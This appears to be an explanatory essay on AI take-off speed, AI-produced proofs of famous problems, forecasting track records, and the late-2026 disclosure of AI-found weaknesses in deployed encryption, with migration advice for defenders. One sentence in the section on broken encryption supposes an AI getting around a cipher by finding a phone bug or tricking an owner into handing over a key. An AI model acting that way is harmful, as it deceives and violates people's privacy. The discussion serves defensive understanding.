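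A sudden proof, however surprising, supports fast take-off only if it would have been less likely under slow take-off. A problem stays unsolved until a model is capable enough to solve it, so sudden results are likely on both views.

Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief in fast take-off. They think a burst of famous theorems had an 80% chance of happening by now if take-off will be fast, and 60% if it will be slow. After the burst, their belief should rise to about 36%. If they had put the chance under slow take-off at 20% instead, their belief should rise to about 63%. The size of the update therefore depends on how likely the burst was under slow take-off, and the threshold explanation is a reason to set that probability high.

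Better evidence for fast take-off would be an event that slow take-off makes improbable. For example, one company might solve problem after problem for a year while rivals with similar budgets solved none, or a model might succeed across a whole field where its immediate predecessors had never come close. Measurements of the pace of AI research are also more informative than theorems, because both views are about that pace.

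The lack of a jump in the record doesn't imply that take-off will be slow either, since progress can be continuous and still very steep. In Tom Davidson's forecast, which Astral Codex Ten discusses, significantly superhuman AI follows within a year of AI that can do every human job.

### Does fast take-off imply broken encryption?

Even a very intelligent machine can break a cipher only if an attack exists. Faster discovery or more computing power spent on thinking will not produce an algorithm that mathematics rules out.

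In some cases we know there is no breakthrough to find. Nobody will ever find a matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4, because OpenAI's lower bound rules it out. A famous example in encryption is the one-time pad, in which sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text then reveals nothing about the message except its length. For every possible message of that length, there is a key that would have produced the same encrypted text, so even a superintelligence could not tell which message was sent.

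One-time pads are provably secure but too cumbersome for ordinary use, and the schemes people rely on have no such proof. Proving a public-key scheme secure in general would require proving that P differs from NP, which nobody has done. An efficient attack on ML-KEM may or may not exist, and whether it does is a mathematical fact that advances in computing can't change.

Take-off speed can change when somebody finds an attack on a cipher. If an easy attack exists, researchers will probably find it soon even without a fast take-off. If one exists but is very hard to find, a fast take-off could bring its discovery forward by decades. If none exists, a fast take-off does not change the cipher's mathematics.

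Suppose, as a rough example, that there is a 20% chance that a practical attack on a scheme exists. Even a perfect searcher then has only a 20% chance of breaking it. Now suppose an AI that would find an existing attack 90% of the time searches and fails. The chance that an attack exists falls to about 2.4%. Fast discovery could therefore make a sound scheme more trustworthy, as long as searchers report their failures honestly and say how hard they tried.

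The attack also has to be practical. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices exists, and it still endangers no key in use.

Shor's algorithm could already break the older public-key schemes if a large enough quantum computer existed. A fast take-off could therefore do harm without any new mathematics, by helping engineers build that computer sooner. An AI trying to read someone's messages could also get around the cipher by finding a bug in the phone or tricking the owner into handing over the key. A fast take-off would threaten secrets, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to broken encryption.

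The reverse inference is no better. Nobody took the sudden collapse of SIKE in 2022 as a sign of an intelligence explosion.

### How unreleased models make steady progress look sudden

AI companies use models internally before selling them, and they never sell some of them. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal result in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't plan to release a model with that level of ability "for many months". Redwood Research published a comment inferring that GPT-5, then about to be released, might be well behind what OpenAI already had. The August 2026 results on the Riemann zeta function and on OpenAI's ten problems also came from models the public could not use.

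If public models always trailed internal ones by the same amount, say six months, outsiders would see the same steady progress six months late, without a jump. Progress falsely appears to jump when they compare a public model with an internal one.

Suppose a company's internal models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the recent pace, and its public models follow half a year behind. The best public model scores 160. The company then announces that an internal model scoring 167 has proved a new theorem. Outsiders see a seven-point jump in a day, while the company's researchers have seen gains of a little over one point a month. If those seven points also enable the model to solve many open problems, outsiders will see many new theorems at once.

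Changes in the delay have a similar effect. If a company holds back two generations for safety testing and then releases the second, its progress will appear to stall and then jump, even if it improved at a steady rate throughout.

Secrecy can also hide a real acceleration. Many people shortened their forecasts after METR reported what it had seen inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks why they needed METR's report before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. One reason is that both companies gain from a reputation for speed, so an outside check was worth waiting for. But he is right that some of the surprise came from people having chosen to discount the companies' statements, not from a sudden change in the technology.

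This complicates Christiano's argument. A slightly worse version may well come first, but it can warn only people who know about it. If a company develops the worse version in spring and the better one in summer but announces both in autumn, the take-off will be gradual for its staff and sudden for everyone else.

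## What did forecasters expect, and what do they expect next?

In 2023, AI researchers thought it would take about 27 years for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, but it took three. Estimates from prediction markets and professional forecasters were closer, though most of them also implied that such a result was unlikely before 2030.

### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey took place in spring 2016, and each researcher saw only a few of the questions. The combined estimate from 45 answers gave AI even odds of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest within 33.8 years, or by around 2050. Another 31 people estimated when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems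 fit for today's top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove", and their combined answer was 43.4 years, or about 2059.

The group asked almost identical questions in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and again in autumn 2023. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers, about 250 for each task. By then the date for top-journal theorems had moved earlier, to about 2045. The researchers also estimated when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". Their answer was about 2050.

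The forecasts about top-journal theorems are partly defensible because they required AI to generate the theorems as well as prove them. AI now proves such theorems in large numbers, but people still choose most of the targets, so that condition remains largely unmet. The forecast about unsolved problems can't be defended this way, because it allowed people to supply the list of problems, and most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The survey also counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, which is a looser standard than having done it.

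Small changes in wording can shift these dates by many years. When the 2023 survey asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 17 years away. When it gave fixed years and asked for probabilities instead, the implied date was 34 years away. Even if the format that produced the earlier date had halved the 27-year forecast, that forecast would still have been about a decade too late.

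The researchers were too optimistic about at least one task. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker in 5.6 years, by about 2022, but the 2023 respondents still expected this to happen in the future.

### What markets and forecasting panels expected

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. In 2024, its users gave a 1% chance of a yes to clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of July 2025. No AI system solved one by then. In January 2025, users gave a 58% chance of a yes to Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which counted solutions by people as well as by AI.

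They were less hopeful about AI working alone. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) of a Millennium problem also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof. Peer review is slow, which may explain why the dates were late, but the requirement was the same both times, so it can't explain why the forecast moved later. If forecasters think an event is equally likely in any month, its expected date slips by a month for every month that passes without it. Here 17 months passed and the date slipped by 24, as if the olympiad gold medals of 2025 had been no news at all. (Only 14 and then 17 people had answered, so a few newcomers could have caused much of the change.)

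The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel, LEAP, which includes "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. They gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A play-money market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, stood at 31% in July 2025.

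Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains how one panellist, Dan Mayland, reached different numbers. He read the question as requiring the Clay Mathematics Institute to declare the problem solved. Clay considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one.

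Hassabis's date was nearly right, although OpenAI produced a proof first. Mayland will probably be right about 2027 too, but mainly because of how long Clay waits before considering a proof. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, so Clay can't consider it before autumn 2028. Clay took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize problem solved earlier. If it takes that long again, even the 2030 question will resolve to no.

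### The scorecard

| Forecast | Date made | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best Putnam entrants | Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2050 | December 2025: AI solved all 12 problems, four of them after the contest ended |
| Robot folds laundry like a shop worker | Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2022 | Researchers were still forecasting it in 2023 |
| AI routinely chooses and proves top-journal theorems | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2045 | 2026: many proofs, but people chose most of the targets |
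| AI solves a problem of the Millennium kind | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | clearthis and Caracoa, 2024 | 1% chance | It did not |
| Anyone solves another before 2028 | Metaculus, January 2025 | 58% chance | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind solves one | Hassabis, early 2025 | Mid-2026 | OpenAI did, in September 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve one by 2030 | LEAP, autumn 2025 | 20% chance | September 2026, awaiting Clay |
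| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, November 2025 | December 2059 | November 2026 |

The date in the Riemann forecast was 33 years too late, the largest miss in the table. The forecast appeared beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Metaculus users put the chance at 38% at the time.

Most forecasts in the scorecard were too slow, but they are not fully independent tests, because the rapid improvement of reasoning models upset most of them at once. If that improvement had stalled in 2025, the same people would have looked well calibrated. The forecast that AI had a 20% chance by 2030 is also hard to fault on its own, because events with a 20% chance do happen. The survey and Metaculus dates are stronger evidence of a shared mistake, because they were wrong by decades in the same direction.

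Experts who made informal forecasts did no better. Aaronson recounts that the computer scientist Ernest Davis bet $100 that AI would not win olympiad gold by December 4, 2026, and lost in 2025. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in and verifying the details of his informal proofs. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

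Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, scored his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding a slightly better approximate answer is very hard. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, and OpenAI released a proof that October. The last forecast was correct as worded, because a "by year X" forecast counts as correct however early the event comes. Gasarch still calls it "wrong really", because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years.

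### Why extrapolation works poorly

No partial score shows how close a theorem is to being proved. At dinner on November 19, 2026, someone asked Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that one could no longer be sure of such things, and woke up the next morning to news of the proof. Partial results had appeared earlier that year, but none showed how quickly the remaining gap was closing.

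Some of the algorithms people forecast also turn out not to exist. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. The record can't reach 2, so any forecast of when it would was wrong. Forecasters can't tell from a trend in AI ability whether an algorithm exists.

Outsiders also see only what companies choose to publish. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release, which included the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in a manuscript dated 13 days earlier. On November 25, Aaronson wrote that some new algorithms would break encryption now in use, and that he was virtually certain AI companies already had such results. Ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in deployed systems. Aaronson's forecast was good, but he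 had sources inside the field, and someone extrapolating from published papers could not have made it.

### P versus NP

With the Riemann hypothesis proved, P versus NP is arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two specialists disagree sharply about how soon it will be solved. Aaronson wrote on November 25 that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far". Fortnow effectively replied on December 3, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that he also believes P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

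Aaronson's confidence comes from a series of impossibility proofs. OpenAI proved that the matrix multiplication exponent exceeds 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The proofs that VP differs from VNP had come a day earlier. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded that problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

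However, the warm-up was proved only by a narrow margin. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications. This bound eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, which is all the conjecture requires. But for a 256-by-256 grid, with base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, the bound is only 2^16, or 65,536, the number of entries in the grid. The best known method takes about 2^256 steps.

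Fortnow argues that the full problem is different in kind, because a proof must show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network. Nobody understands computation well enough to explain why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

A reader objected in the comments that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Proving it meant ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did so with tools that did not exist when Kepler posed the problem. The reader added that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people would fail for centuries.

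The objection is a good one, and Fortnow's own record supports it, since he said in November that he had given up predicting what AI will prove next. The lack of a known approach is a weaker reason for doubt than it was a year ago, because Aaronson had thought the matrix bound about equally far off. But the recent lower bounds all concern calculations built from arithmetic operations, whereas P ≠ NP covers every kind of computation. These results are a reason to take the possibility of an early proof seriously, but they don't support any particular date.

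Neither man gave a date, but 21 Metaculus users did in November 2025. Their median forecast for P versus NP was September 2072. That figure deserves little weight because the same page was off by 33 years on the Riemann hypothesis. The page's predicted order, with Yang–Mills first, Riemann second and P versus NP last, has held up better. So far, half of Yang–Mills was resolved in October, Riemann was resolved in November, and P versus NP is still open.

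### The mass gap, factoring and lattices

The median Metaculus forecast for a solution to the whole Yang–Mills problem was May 2052. That forecast is out of date because it predates OpenAI's proof that the theory exists, though MathWorld still lists the mass gap as open. The proof shows that AI can work at this level of difficulty, so the forecast date should now be much earlier. It should remain very uncertain, because the same method may not work for the mass gap.

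Experts have said more about the direction of progress on factoring and lattices than about its timing. Aaronson's forecast about deployed encryption did not name a scheme, and he said he was much less confident about what the companies had discovered than that they had discovered something. The expert panel that reviewed Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices expects improvements in the near future, but leaves open whether they will ever help to break a real system. Both forecasts are too vague to score. The improvements could, for example, reduce the lattice attack from 2^1000 operations to 2^900, which would be real progress but would change nothing for users.

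A fast factoring algorithm for ordinary computers is the hardest of these to put a date on, because nobody has shown that one exists. One could exist even if P ≠ NP, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the question.

### General AI

Forecasts of general AI depend on how forecasters define it. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expects it within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, his DeepMind co-founder, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg has used that term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Hassabis has proposed deriving general relativity as a test, which most people could not pass, so Legg's bar is lower and the two forecasts are compatible.

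Both men help run a company that gains from excitement about AI, but Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems was more accurate than any survey. Some forecasters outside the companies are almost as bold. Aaronson wrote in November that many of the smartest people he knows expect recursive self-improvement within 12 to 18 months.

The broader panels' forecasts have also moved, but less. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. But they said machines would not be able to take over every *occupation* until 2116. Since the two questions describe nearly the same thing, the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind. In April and May 2026, before the famous proofs, LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's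 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a 35% chance that it will be comparable to electricity and another 35% that it will be at least as momentous as agriculture.

### How to ask a better question

Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a fill-in-the-blank template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some rate of success. People who argue about whether AI "can do mathematics" often have different tools, expenses, levels of supervision, tasks or success rates in mind.

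The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a more specific test, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes. A theorem prover would receive the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, and would have to decide without outside data or theory whether it is true. The target is clear, but a forecaster would still need a deadline and a limit on computing power.

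The mass gap shows how to fix all the details. "Will AI solve Yang–Mills soon?" is useless as a forecasting question. A better version is: "Before January 1, 2029, will anyone publish a Lean proof that pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions has a mass gap?" It still needs a few rules:

- **Target.** Physicists write the exact theorem in Lean before anyone makes a forecast. The first theorem OpenAI offered for the existence of the theory was too weak, and a committee had to devise stronger tests afterwards.
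- **Means of checking.** Lean's developers run the file and confirm that it proves that theorem from the standard axioms. Nobody has to wait for a journal or for Clay.
- **Deadline.** The proof must be public by the last day of 2028. One that a company finds in time but announces in 2029 does not count.
- **Other outcomes.** Forecasters give separate probabilities to a proof, a disproof and neither, so that a surprise in the mathematics does not look like a failure of AI.

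Whether AI found the proof should be a second question, with its own rule for how much human guidance is allowed. If the two questions are combined, as in LEAP's "solve or substantially assist", a panel has to judge the answer.

Forecasters can then compare their accuracy using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. If LEAP's 2030 question resolves to yes, Mayland's 40% forecast will score 0.36 and the experts' 20% forecast will score 0.64. If Clay takes as long as it did with the Poincaré conjecture, the question will resolve to no, and the experts will score 0.04 to Mayland's 0.16, even though an AI solved the problem in 2026.

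## How much warning would a break of widely used encryption give?

The warning before past breaks of cryptographic schemes has ranged from none to more than ten years. The first public sign of serious trouble with SIKE was an attack that recovered keys in about an hour. For the hash function SHA-1, 12 years passed between the first theoretical attack and the first public demonstration of one. Some organisations are still replacing SHA-1, so how much warning is enough depends on how long it takes to replace an algorithm.

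### How long replacement takes

SHA-1 produces 160-bit fingerprints, so finding two files with the same fingerprint should take about 2^80 operations. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer but still too many to run at the time. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first matching pair in February 2017. The main web browsers stopped accepting certificates that relied on SHA-1 at about the same time. NIST has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for phasing it out completely, 25 years after the 2005 attack.

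Much of the delay arises because both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm. A website can't drop the old one until nearly all its visitors have updated their software, and some devices never update. Attackers can exploit the old algorithm in the meantime. In 2012, eight years after Wang's team showed that MD5 was unsafe, researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that exploited MD5 to pass as a genuine Microsoft update.

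People replace public-key schemes just as slowly. RSA, the oldest practical one, is still in use. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts that the NSA urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later, it told those who had not yet moved to save their money and prepare for post-quantum schemes instead.

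The current official timetables also run for years:

| Who | What | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New equipment uses post-quantum schemes | January 1, 2027 |
| US government, most important systems | Key exchange, then signatures | 2030, then 2031 |
| US government, everything else | Full move | 2035 |
| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems | January 1, 2031 |
| UK organisations | Full move | 2035 |

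The 2030, 2031 and 2035 dates for the US government come from an executive order of June 2026, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for urgent action on December 2 but kept its dates, as *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (KBY Technologies, 2026) points out. The US dates may soon change, because NIST said on December 3 that it would publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring the older schemes, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to replace those schemes in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

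AI's results have come much faster than this. Anthropic's attack on HAWK and its papers on lattices came about four months apart, and the US government announced weaknesses in deployed systems two days after the papers. At one notable result every four months, another 12 would arrive before the UK's 2031 deadline. That is not a forecast, and most of the results so far concern candidates, weakened versions or impossibly large keys. But research may now move too fast for a plan that assumes 12 years between a theoretical attack and a practical one.

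### Traffic recorded today

Even an early warning would not protect encrypted traffic that someone has already recorded, because they can keep it and read it after a break. The NSA (2026) says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for judging the danger. Let x be how long a secret must stay secret, y how long it takes to move to safe encryption, and z how long until an attacker can break the current scheme. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early.

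Suppose a hospital sends records that must stay private for 30 years, needs five years to change its encryption, and uses encryption that will be broken in ten years. The records it sends just before the change should stay private until year 35, but anyone who stored them can read them from year ten. If the hospital changed its encryption today, everything it sent afterwards would be safe from this break, but it could not protect records that someone had already stored.

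The risk depends on whose traffic it is. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he doesn't much mind who can read his shopping history by then. Current browsers and the Signal messaging app already mostly protect ordinary users against later decryption, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026).

Signatures are different because forging one tomorrow doesn't reveal what somebody sent yesterday, so defenders have until the break to replace them. But replacing signatures takes longer than replacing key exchange. Two computers that switch to a safe key exchange protect their conversation at once, even if nobody else switches, while a new signature scheme protects nobody until everyone stops accepting the old one. If a browser trusts 100 authorities to vouch for websites and 99 have upgraded, an attacker can still forge the signature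 of the last.

### The rumours of November 2026

The lattice papers were an accidental test of how well a new discovery can be kept secret. Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and planned to publish two weeks later.

Word got out within nine days. On November 25, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was almost certain AI companies had made an unpublished discovery about encryption. By his own account, he also tried to explain that it posed no imminent danger to encryption in use. According to Otto, the Guardian reported that Saturday that AI companies were withholding findings that might upend internet security. CIRG, the panel that later assessed the papers, announced itself at around the same time. Its members had formed it to review advances in cryptanalysis and help people respond to them, but its announcement, with nothing yet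 published for it to review, led to more speculation.

The title of the main paper leaked too. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. A good hash can't be reversed, but anyone can guess a title, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Aaronson reports that Michael DeBono had two AI models generate plausible titles until one matched. Anthropic published the papers that evening, November 30.

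Keeping the lattice algorithm secret for two weeks protected nobody, because the algorithm is far too slow to threaten any key in use. Aaronson reasonably asked why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began, but the delay allowed CIRG to publish its estimate of how much computation the attack needs on the same day as the papers. Without that estimate, the first reports would have been based only on a frightening title.

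### What is known about the weaknesses in deployed systems

Two days later, a second set of findings became public, and many people confused it with the first. On December 2, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't say which algorithms it affected or whether it needed a quantum computer.

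By December 6 the main claims stood as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in some cryptography in use | Confirmed by both companies and by US and UK agencies |
| The weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves | Inferred from official advice, with support from an unnamed source |
| RSA has fallen | Rumour, with no published break |
| Someone has used the weaknesses to read real traffic | No public evidence |

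*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that someone has probably used ordinary computers to break or badly weaken the 256-bit elliptic curves that secure much of the web. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, bases this on the NSA telling operators to look for every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and accepting P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys as stopgaps. The security writer Bruce Schneier then said a reliable source had told him that P-256, the most common 256-bit curve in government standards, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for attacks too slow to run.

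The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency had not approved any of the listed algorithms for national security systems, and its guidance doesn't call them broken or weakened. A better clue is that the NSA now permits a combined key exchange it used to advise against, apparently because it is the quickest to roll out. The change shows that the agency is in a hurry, but it doesn't show which algorithm the agency is worried about.

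There is even less evidence for the rumour about RSA. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He later softened this to advice to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. Bellovin, by contrast, reasons from the same guidelines that if RSA is still an acceptable stopgap, AI has probably not made progress on factoring.

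### Who should hear first?

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack on the scheme in June and told the public in July. This worked well because the designers could check the result and withdraw the scheme before anyone depended on it. Software bugs are usually handled in a similar way, with the finder telling the software's maker privately and waiting for a fix.

A weakness in the mathematics of a deployed scheme doesn't fit this practice, because no single manufacturer can repair it. Millions of organisations have to change their systems, which they can't do without learning that something is wrong. Publishing the attack lets them see which systems to change first, but it also lets criminals attack those that haven't changed. If the finder keeps the attack secret, neither the organisations nor the criminals have it until somebody else finds it.

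How long silence helps depends on how quickly somebody else finds the flaw. Suppose a hostile group has a 5% chance each month of doing so. The chance that it has succeeded is about 26% after six months and 71% after two years. Silence could then buy time for software updates but not for a migration that lasts until 2035. Real rates are unknown, but OpenAI and Anthropic say that their researchers found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such discoveries are within reach of any laboratory with a similar model. (They don't say whether they found the same ones.)

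The companies told the government, acknowledged publicly that the weaknesses exist, and withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. They reject calls to stop such research, arguing that foreign laboratories would continue it. Anthropic was at least consistent in how it handled its two sets of findings, because it published the harmless attack in full and withheld the potentially harmful one.

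The weakness of a middle course is that attackers learn there is something to find while most defenders learn very little. Soghoian, a privacy researcher, objects that NIST named no algorithms, that the experts who know more have promised to keep quiet, and that everybody else has to work from hints. He fears a rushed replacement that takes down important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, but he is right that the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics.

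His complaint about hints is the strongest part of his case. Valsorda published his guess about elliptic curves on the day the NSA's advice came out. If Valsorda's guess is right, keeping the algorithm's name secret hid almost nothing from a capable attacker; otherwise, some engineers are now hurrying to replace the wrong algorithm. The agencies could have named the affected schemes without describing the attack.

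Aaronson's critics also thought he should have kept quiet. Hundreds of people online accused him of spreading rumours or seeking attention, and one demanded that his university fire him. Aaronson replied that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him directly. The lattice papers confirmed that there had been a discovery. Still, his critics have a point about usefulness, since a system administrator can't act on a warning that names no scheme. Aaronson said on November 30 that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to encryption in use, only many rumours that he couldn't trace.

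### What defenders should do now

Almost all experts agree that the first step is to continue the move to post-quantum schemes. NIST (2026) remains confident in its new standards after assessing the lattice papers. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Waiting for better schemes would leave people using the old ones, which the new weaknesses and a future quantum computer may both threaten.

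CIRG also recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can support and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. In a hybrid of this kind, two computers agree on one key with ML-KEM and another with, say, an elliptic curve, then mix the two, so an attacker has to break both schemes. If the chance of a break within ten years were 10% for one scheme and 20% for the other, and the breaks were independent, the chance of both would be 2%. But the breaks may be related, because an AI that can break one scheme might also be able to break the other.

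Elliptic curves add less than 3% to the data that ML-KEM-768 needs to set up a key. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June against throwing away a widely deployed safeguard that adds so little overhead. But if Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, the most common hybrid already depends almost entirely on ML-KEM. Combining ML-KEM with a scheme based on error-correcting codes, such as HQC, would be a better long-term safeguard, since the two rest on different mathematics and nobody has published a practical quantum attack on either.

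The third recommendation is agility, meaning that engineers can swap one scheme for another without rebuilding the system. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, drew the same lesson from Yilei Chen's failed attack on lattices, asking what would have happened if nobody had found the mistake. To prepare, an organisation needs a list of every place it uses cryptography, and its devices need spare memory and processing power because the next scheme may have larger keys. The organisation must also be able to switch the old scheme off, or attackers will ask to use it.

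CIRG has asked AI companies to report their failed attacks, which would help people decide which encryption schemes to switch to. Reporting that a scheme withstood an attack carries little risk, so there is less reason to keep failed attacks secret than successful ones.

### What would still help in a fast take-off

If AI's ability in cryptanalysis rose sharply within a few months, the measures that already exist as software would help most. The times in this table are rough.

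| Measure | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Switch browsers, apps and servers to hybrid key exchange | Days to months | Getting people to install updates |
| Delete stored secrets that nobody needs | Days to months | Finding them |
| Replace certificates inside one organisation | Months | Finding every system that trusts the old ones |
| Replace signature keys built into hardware | Years | Replacing the devices |
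| Standardise a scheme on new mathematics | Years | Giving experts time to attack it |

Small networks, such as those of an embassy or a bank, could also quickly switch to delivering secret keys by courier and encrypting messages with AES, which needs no public-key scheme. This would not work for online shopping, where buyers and sellers are strangers, but it would keep some essential communications private while everyone else replaced the broken encryption.

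A fast take-off could also speed up defence. AI agents could search a company's code for old algorithms, then write and test replacements. They could also attack a proposed scheme more thoroughly in a month than people have managed in years. A fast take-off would help much less with hardware. Many devices use a key fixed in a chip to check that software updates are genuine, and the NSA warns that this mechanism may be impossible to change after purchase. An electricity meter installed in 2027 with a 15-year life will still be checking updates in 2042 with the signature scheme its maker chose.
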